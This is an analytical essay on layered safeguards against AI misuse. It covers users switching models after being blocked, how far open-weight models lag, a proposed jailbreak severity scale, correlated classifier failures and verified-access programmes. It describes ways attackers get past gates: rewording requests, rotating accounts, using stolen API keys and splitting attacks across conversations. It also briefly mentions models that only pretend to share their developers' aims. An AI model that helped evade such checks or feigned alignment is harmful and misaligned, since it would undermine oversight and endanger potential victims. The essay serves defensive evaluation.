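Other actors combine models from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly stopping people who seemed to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had recently flagged an actor OpenAI had previously disrupted. Models that are each safe alone can be misused together, because a user can get innocent-looking pieces from one and use another to turn them to a harmful purpose.

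These cases show that users can easily switch between models, but not that a block made them switch. The Chinese-language accounts may have preferred DeepSeek for its price, and the actor that both companies caught may have been using both models all along.

#### Moving to weaker models and other accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic says safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

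The gate may well have deterred attackers, but there are other explanations. Fable 5 was on general sale for barely two of those nine months and cost twice as much as Opus. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so the collection is not a count of all misuse. If attackers avoided Fable because of its gate, many probably used an Opus model instead, which is roughly where the gate would have sent their requests.

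Attackers blocked from one model could still do serious harm with another. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another theft by the same affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic found that the attacks in its report relied on familiar techniques, but that AI had reduced the labour they required. A fallback model can therefore save a criminal weeks of work even if it can't invent a new attack.

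Changing accounts is also common. An operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts, expects the operator to try again, and has built detection based on the operation's behaviour. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's account.

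A new account helps someone escape a ban, but Fable 5's classifiers will check the same request there too. A stolen key could be more useful if the gate also considers the account's history, as Anthropic wants its gates for Opus 5 and 5.5 to do, because the attacker might benefit from the real owner's good record.

Some criminals don't regard generally available models as good enough. A Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed. This is only one actor, but someone with an equally good substitute would have had little reason to try so hard. The last row of the table is therefore probably too pessimistic for the strongest models, at least while they are new.

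No developer can measure displacement using only its own data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. But developers could compare lists of the actors they ban. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. If other companies checked how many of the people behind those accounts appeared on their services before and after the bans, they could replace the guess of one half in the worked example with at least a rough minimum.

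### What happens when crime prevention blocks a crime

Criminologists have much better measurements of displacement, mostly from *situational crime prevention*. This approach makes a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting, for example by tightening security at cash machines. Critics often assume that offenders then go somewhere else.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested this assumption on 102 evaluations of such projects. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, such as a move to another place, target or time. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, some displacement appeared in 26% of the 572 checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*.

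The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of blocked crime that moved. For 13 studies, the reviewers could compare the amount of crime that moved elsewhere with the amount the project prevented. On average, the amount that moved was smaller.

Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* gives two reasons why crime may also fall beyond a measure's direct targets. Offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, and they overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. Similarly, a person whom Fable 5's gate flags might assume that every Claude model, or even ChatGPT, is monitored for the same thing. Developers can make that assumption partly true by sharing what they know about the people they ban, as Anthropic did in several of its 2026 cases.

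But the comparison with crime probably makes gates look more effective than they are. Offenders are more likely to move when another opportunity is nearby and familiar. A burglar who moves to a new district has to learn its streets and escape routes, whereas a person who leaves Claude for another chat model can paste in the same request. With an open-weight model, they also leave no record with any developer. The Center warns that even displacement of ordinary crime can go undetected if offenders move to places where researchers have no data.

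Whether blocked misuse moves also depends on motivation. Casual offenders tend to give up, while career criminals and people motivated by money tend to look for another way. A gate may therefore deter many curious teenagers but hardly any professional extortionists. In the earlier variation of the worked example, five of the 100 dangerous requests cause 81% of the harm. If the people who made those five requests find an equal substitute, 81% of the harm remains even if everyone else gives up.

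Another difference is that the models outside a gate keep improving, whereas a district next to a well-guarded one doesn't become much easier to burgle every few months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer can't monitor its use, ban anyone or withdraw it. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals too. A gate on another model can therefore keep an ability from determined attackers at most until an open-weight model of similar ability is released.

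As of May 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many tests, and compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking ability, which may differ from an average over many subjects. Its tests, published in July, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company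 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it used far fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

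If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, an open-weight model would have caught up between August and November. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. Test results for Kimi K3, the next major open-weight model, support that caution. The Decoder reports that in joint tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards also did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks.

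#### What a few months are worth

When attackers are willing to wait, a gate reduces harm only as much as defenders manage to prevent during the delay. Suppose a blocked attacker waits five months, then downloads an open-weight model and uses it to try to break into a shop's login system. The gate has achieved nothing unless something has changed in the meantime, such as the shop's administrator fixing the flaw the attacker planned to use, which would prevent the attack.

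Organisations with access to the strongest closed models can search their own software for flaws and repair them before attackers have comparable tools. AISI also points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security measures and AI-assisted defence. Repairs help only those who install them, though, and publishing a repair can help attackers, who can sometimes work out the original flaw from it.

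Needless switches can also waste some of the time a gate gains, because they slow defenders down without making attackers wait any longer. This is a strong reason to pair a wide gate with quick trusted access for defenders. A few months may be worth less in biology, because developing and testing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating software. AISI's estimate doesn't cover biology, so the lag there could be longer or shorter.

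### A scale for the severity of a bypass

If outside models can already do what a gate blocks, getting past the gate gives an attacker little. Anthropic has tried to build this idea into a common standard. On 30 June 2026, as it prepared to restore Fable 5 after the suspension, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak, the basis of the scale it was developing with other companies:

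- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In July, Anthropic published a fuller draft that turns these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. For instance, they might raise it if the problem has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

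Capability gain is scored first, and a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Finding it with a jailbroken model today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it.

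In terms of the risk formula, capability gain is roughly hP minus the harm an attacker could do with the best outside tool. That is the right comparison for an attacker who is ready to switch tools. The draft also counts speeding up experts as a gain, which is important because the criminals in Anthropic's threat report gained mostly speed and labour, not new techniques.

By this measure, the bypass that led to the June suspension would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives this result. But officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to compare a minor bypass with a dangerous one, and even an imperfect scale would have given them something specific to argue about.

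The bigger weakness is that a jailbreak's score can fall because other developers become less careful. Suppose a request causes 40 units of harm when sent to the best outside model and 100 when sent to a jailbroken primary model, so the jailbreak scores 60. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the score drops to zero, although the public is in more danger than before. A low score therefore shows only that the jailbreak adds little to the harm people can already do with other models.

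### Do substitutes excuse weaker safeguards?

A developer could take the argument further and loosen its gate whenever an outside model offers the same help. In those cases the gate would remove little risk, but every needless switch to the fallback model would still leave an honest user worse off. Anthropic already does this to a limited extent by being more lenient with searches for software flaws that other widely available models can find.

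The problem with rejecting a gate because blocked users will switch models is that every developer could make the same argument. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and attackers will use either. With no gates, the 100 dangerous requests in the worked example cause 10,000 units of harm. If only one company adds a gate, the users it catches move to the other company's model and total harm stays at 10,000. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own gate would achieve nothing.

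If both companies add the gate from the worked example, five requests get past the first gate an attacker tries. About five more get past the second, assuming the gates make independent mistakes. The rest go to a fallback model, and total harm falls 54%, to about 4,600 units. If the companies had relied on accurate statements about each gate alone, they would have accepted about 5,400 units of harm that they could have prevented together.

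This reply holds only to the extent that someone can still restrict the substitute. A rival that runs the model on its own servers can still add a gate, but a developer that loosens its own gate in the meantime gives the rival an excuse not to. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If such a model can do the same job as the gated one, a strict gate mostly inconveniences defenders, whatever developers agree to do.

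Even then, some attackers won't switch. In the worked example, the gate still removes 38% of the harm when half the caught users switch to a model that is nearly as dangerous. A developer that wants to loosen its gate should therefore show that the substitute can complete the whole task, at a similar cost and without requiring more skill from the user. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, so its availability could at most justify a looser gate for the opening steps.

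## Do the other safeguards still work when the gate fails?

Some attackers keep rewording a request until Fable 5 answers it, rather than giving up or moving to another model. In the worked example, five of the 100 dangerous requests get through. How much harm those five do depends on the safeguards around the gate. The table lists these safeguards in the order a request reaches them.

| Layer | What it adds to the others |
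|---|---|
| 1. Account check | The user's identity, organisation and sign-in security |
| 2. Gate | A check of the request before the primary model writes anything |
| 3. The model's trained refusals | The model's own reasoning as it works through the task |
| 4. Output check | The answer, which can be dangerous even if the request looked mild |
| 5. Later review of stored traffic | Many requests together, from different conversations and days |
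| 6. Account ban | No new information, but it stops every later request from that account |

Suppose an intruder tells Fable 5 that he owns the shop whose login system he wants to break into. Only the account check has much chance of exposing the lie, because the other layers rely almost entirely on what he says. If he splits the attack into mild requests over a week, later review has the best chance of catching him, because it can examine the requests together. But by then he already has the answers, and a ban can only stop him from getting more.

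Real products don't follow this order strictly. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks both the prompt and the answer, so the second and fourth layers share its mistakes. The two stages inside Anthropic's gate also don't count as two layers, because the gate blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If each stage independently missed 10% of dangerous requests, the gate would miss 19%. Two independent layers with the same miss rate would miss only 1%, because either layer could block a request on its own.

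For security work, the safeguard directly behind the gate, the model's own training to refuse, is weaker than it looks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and vetted defenders use Mythos 5 to study how attackers could exploit a flaw. If Anthropic trained the model to refuse that work, those defenders could no longer use it for this purpose. Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the Firefox test, so its training did not stop it from building attacks, at least in a test. When Fable 5's gate misses a request for an exploit, the model will therefore probably write one.

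Trained refusals should work better on requests that no defender has reason to make. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and added automated monitors for subtler signs of suspicious activity.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same request:

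both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss the same requests. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both layers miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Second layer's miss rate on requests the first one missed |
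|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column is the relevant one when the gate has failed. At a correlation of 0.5, a second layer that catches 90% of all dangerous requests catches only 45% of those the gate missed. The layer is still worth having, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share of dangerous requests that get past both layers by a factor of 5.5.

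The same happens in the worked example. Suppose the gate misses 5% of dangerous requests and a second layer behind it misses 20%. If the misses are independent, one dangerous request in 100 gets past both, and the harm is 100 units. At a correlation of 0.3, about 3.6 in 100 do, and about 360 of the original 500 units of harm remain.

With more layers, the error can grow very large. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together in one case out of 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case out of ten, so the last nine techniques add no protection beyond the first.

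### How correlated are real safeguards?

The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested five gates for agents' actions, similar in purpose to Claude Code's auto mode. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block, such as deleting a production database. Four gates were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known dangerous patterns.

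Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.43. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

The rules did much better as a backup. By themselves they missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but they missed only seven of the 59 that got past one of those judges. Together the rules and that judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. A judge from a third developer helped much less, because it failed together with the Claude judges almost as often as they did with each other.

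Improving one layer's score does not necessarily improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the combined system caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those actions. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection of cases they were not written for, so a layer can fail independently of the others and still perform poorly. Nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the gates, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

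One judge's results also show that a layer can depend on another that may not exist. The judge often returned "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate for dangerous actions is 1.4% if someone reviews those cases and 9.8% if no one does.

Larger panels of judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models judging answers. The ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. These judges were assessing answers in general, not guarding against misuse, so the figure is only a rough guide for a panel of safety classifiers.

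#### Hard requests and hard-working attackers

Even layers with nothing in common would show some correlation, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate this effect by putting seven safeguards around a small open-weight model from 2023 and running an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard in turn. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent correlation therefore came from the attack and from the requests, some of which the model answered far more readily than others.

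These correlations can't be used directly in the formula, because it assumes that both safeguards check the same text, and the attack used different wording against each. The tests of the assembled system are more useful. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded against the whole system than the researchers would have predicted from testing its parts.

One of the seven safeguards provided most of the protection. A classifier that checked requests and answers cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Against a second kind of attack, the success rate with that classifier was 19%. A developer who relied on the number of safeguards would have overestimated the protection.

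The assembled system also raised more false alarms than the researchers predicted from its separate parts, refusing 83% of the harmless requests in one test rather than 60%. This is a less familiar drawback of defence in depth. Any layer can block a request, so each layer added to stop dangerous requests also adds a chance of blocking a safe one by mistake.

#### Three reasons layers fail together

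The layers may have learned from similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging other models' answers tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and often inflates the scores of models from its own developer. By analogy, a Claude classifier might miss a disguised request that a Claude model also misses, but this is conjecture because the paper tested factual accuracy, not misuse.

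Layers can also share a definition of harm. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware. If the company used the same rules for its output check and its later review, all three layers would let these scams through, however accurate each classifier was. A separately trained classifier would not help unless it also used different rules.

Finally, layers can lack the same context. Neither the gate nor an output check can determine whether the intruder owns the shop, and adding a second classifier that uses the same text would not help. The remedy is a layer that uses other information, such as an identity check, or one that doesn't depend on judging the user, such as limits on the model's tools and permissions.

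It is often impossible to tell which cause is at work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Possible explanations include shared training, unstated conventions and an overly literal reading of instructions, but the paper's data could not distinguish between them.

In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making a model safe with seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The methods that are cheap to add to today's training, including learning from human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Methods that would cost more or perform worse tend to fail in other conditions. The analysis concerns training methods, not gates, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.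 But it suggests that two models from one developer, trained in much the same way, will have similar gaps in their refusals, which would apply to Fable 5 and the Opus models behind it.

### How the layers help each other

The fallback model's own safeguards are the best documented example, but they don't help when the gate misses a request, because the fallback model never receives it. They reduce the harm from requests the gate catches. In the worked example, the 95 caught requests cause 3,800 of the remaining 4,300 units of harm. If the fallback model's safeguards stopped half of the 3,800, they would remove 1,900 units, compared with only 500 for a perfect safeguard for missed requests.

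Flags can also help a developer decide which accounts to restrict, as they did in OpenAI's account-level system for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a gate misses 5% of dangerous requests and each try is independent, an attacker needs 20 tries on average and gets flagged 19 times along the way. Banning an account after five flags would cut the chance of success from 64% in 20 tries to about 23%. But it would also ban many penetration testers, because most flags are false alarms, so a developer needs more than a count of flags to decide which accounts to restrict. Restrictions also deter only people who can't easily open another account.

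#### Keeping records for 30 days

Conversations can be reviewed later only if they are stored, so in June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for business customers whose conversations had previously not been retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage and extortion using stolen data, become visible only across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI policy head describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Someone defending the company could ask either question on its own.

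Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers may read them in limited cases, such as after an automated system has flagged something, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the remaining conversations after 30 days, so review probably works less well against an attack spread over several months.

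The reason for retaining records is well documented, but the results of retaining them are not. Anthropic could show how much the stored records add by publishing what share of the operations it disrupts it found only by comparing conversations.

#### Charging for refusals

According to its developer guide, Anthropic also charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a request is flagged for biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction, the developer pays even if the model wrote nothing. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity flags if the model hasn't written anything, presumably because too many of them affect honest users.

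The charge is probably a weak deterrent for short requests. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 1,000 blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20. At 100,000 tokens each, as with a long document attached, they would cost $1,000. An attacker using a stolen API key would pay nothing because the key's owner gets the bill, though an unexpected charge might alert the owner to the theft.

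### Who gets trusted access, and what stays switched on

Under trusted access, the developer checks the user more thoroughly and then loosens the gate. This makes sense because an identity check provides information that a text classifier lacks, and its mistakes should be mostly unrelated to the classifier's. But a mistake in the identity check matters much more once the gate is loose.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. It has two tiers:

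- **Daybreak Blue** is open to individuals and organisations. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.
- **Daybreak Red** requires a separate approval of the organisation. It reduces refusals on Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval.

According to OpenAI, individual applicants must be at least 18, live in a region where the programme is available, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in code nobody can copy. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the account security rules. Organisations go through a separate process.

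Some safeguards still apply after a user is approved. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they must follow OpenAI's usage policies. The model may refuse a request, or an automated check may block it, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Users who turn off the required account security can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

Anthropic lifts safeguards separately for each field. At the June launch, cyber defenders in its Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A biologist's stolen account would therefore be of limited use to someone planning a cyberattack. Access was narrow at first. Penn told Axios that month that the company had no clear timeline for a more standardised programme,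 though by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2.

#### Verified accounts as targets

A verified account should be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. In the worked example, an attacker with an ordinary account does an average of 43 units of harm per dangerous request, because the gate usually sends those requests to the fallback model. With a stolen account that has no gate, the attacker would do 100 units per request.

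Trusted access may have led to more thefts, but this is conjecture. OpenAI seems to take the possibility seriously, since it requires physical keys and makes users who have lost their sign-in methods wait 48 hours before recovering an account. Physical keys protect sign-ins but not API keys. Anthropic has documented thefts of ordinary API keys, including those behind the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign, and similar thefts could threaten trusted access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

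Identity checks can also fail without any theft. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to verify again. Some of those owners may have had looser safeguards for a time without being properly verified.

### What zero retention takes away

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their prompts. Under *zero data retention*, the developer stores neither the prompts nor the answers once it has processed a request, apart from narrow legal exceptions. This conflicts with later review because it removes most of the data that review depends on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

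Anthropic expected its 30-day data retention rule to be unpopular, and it was. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. But the headline goes further than Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default and offers eligible businesses zero retention for a limited time, only for the Fable models and mainly for internal applications. The gate and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to those customers.

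Both companies are trying to recover some of the lost review without holding the data. Anthropic plans to combine automated monitoring with storage in a cloud system that the customer controls. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI a short signal about the type of risk. The customer holds either the data or the key that decrypts it. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff can't read the conversation even then. This protects the customer's secrets, but it probably also makes false alarms harder to correct.

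OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have decided that customers with the loosest gates on their strongest cyber models shouldn't be able to opt out of later review as well. OpenAI requires a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing first, and Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention for Mythos. These restrictions are sensible, because a request that passes a loosened gate has fewer layers left to stop it.

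### Can a good gate make the model less safe?

A developer that trusts its gate may put less effort into the model's own refusals, but this is conjecture, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. According to Anthropic's June account, the company moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch to double the number of people working on its safeguards. That shows a serious effort on safeguards overall, but not how the company divided it between the gate and the model.

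Anthropic still has an incentive to rely on the gate. Making the model itself refuse more would affect both Mythos and Fable customers, whereas Anthropic can change the gate for just one product. A gate is also quicker to fix, as the new classifier after Amazon's report showed. Over several releases, a company could reasonably choose the gate each time and end up with a model that refuses very little without it.

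Outsiders could detect such a decline if developers published the primary model's refusal rate on dangerous requests that the gate is known to miss, measured with the gate switched off. A drop in that rate from one version to the next would show that the layer behind the gate was getting weaker, even if the gate's own scores kept improving.
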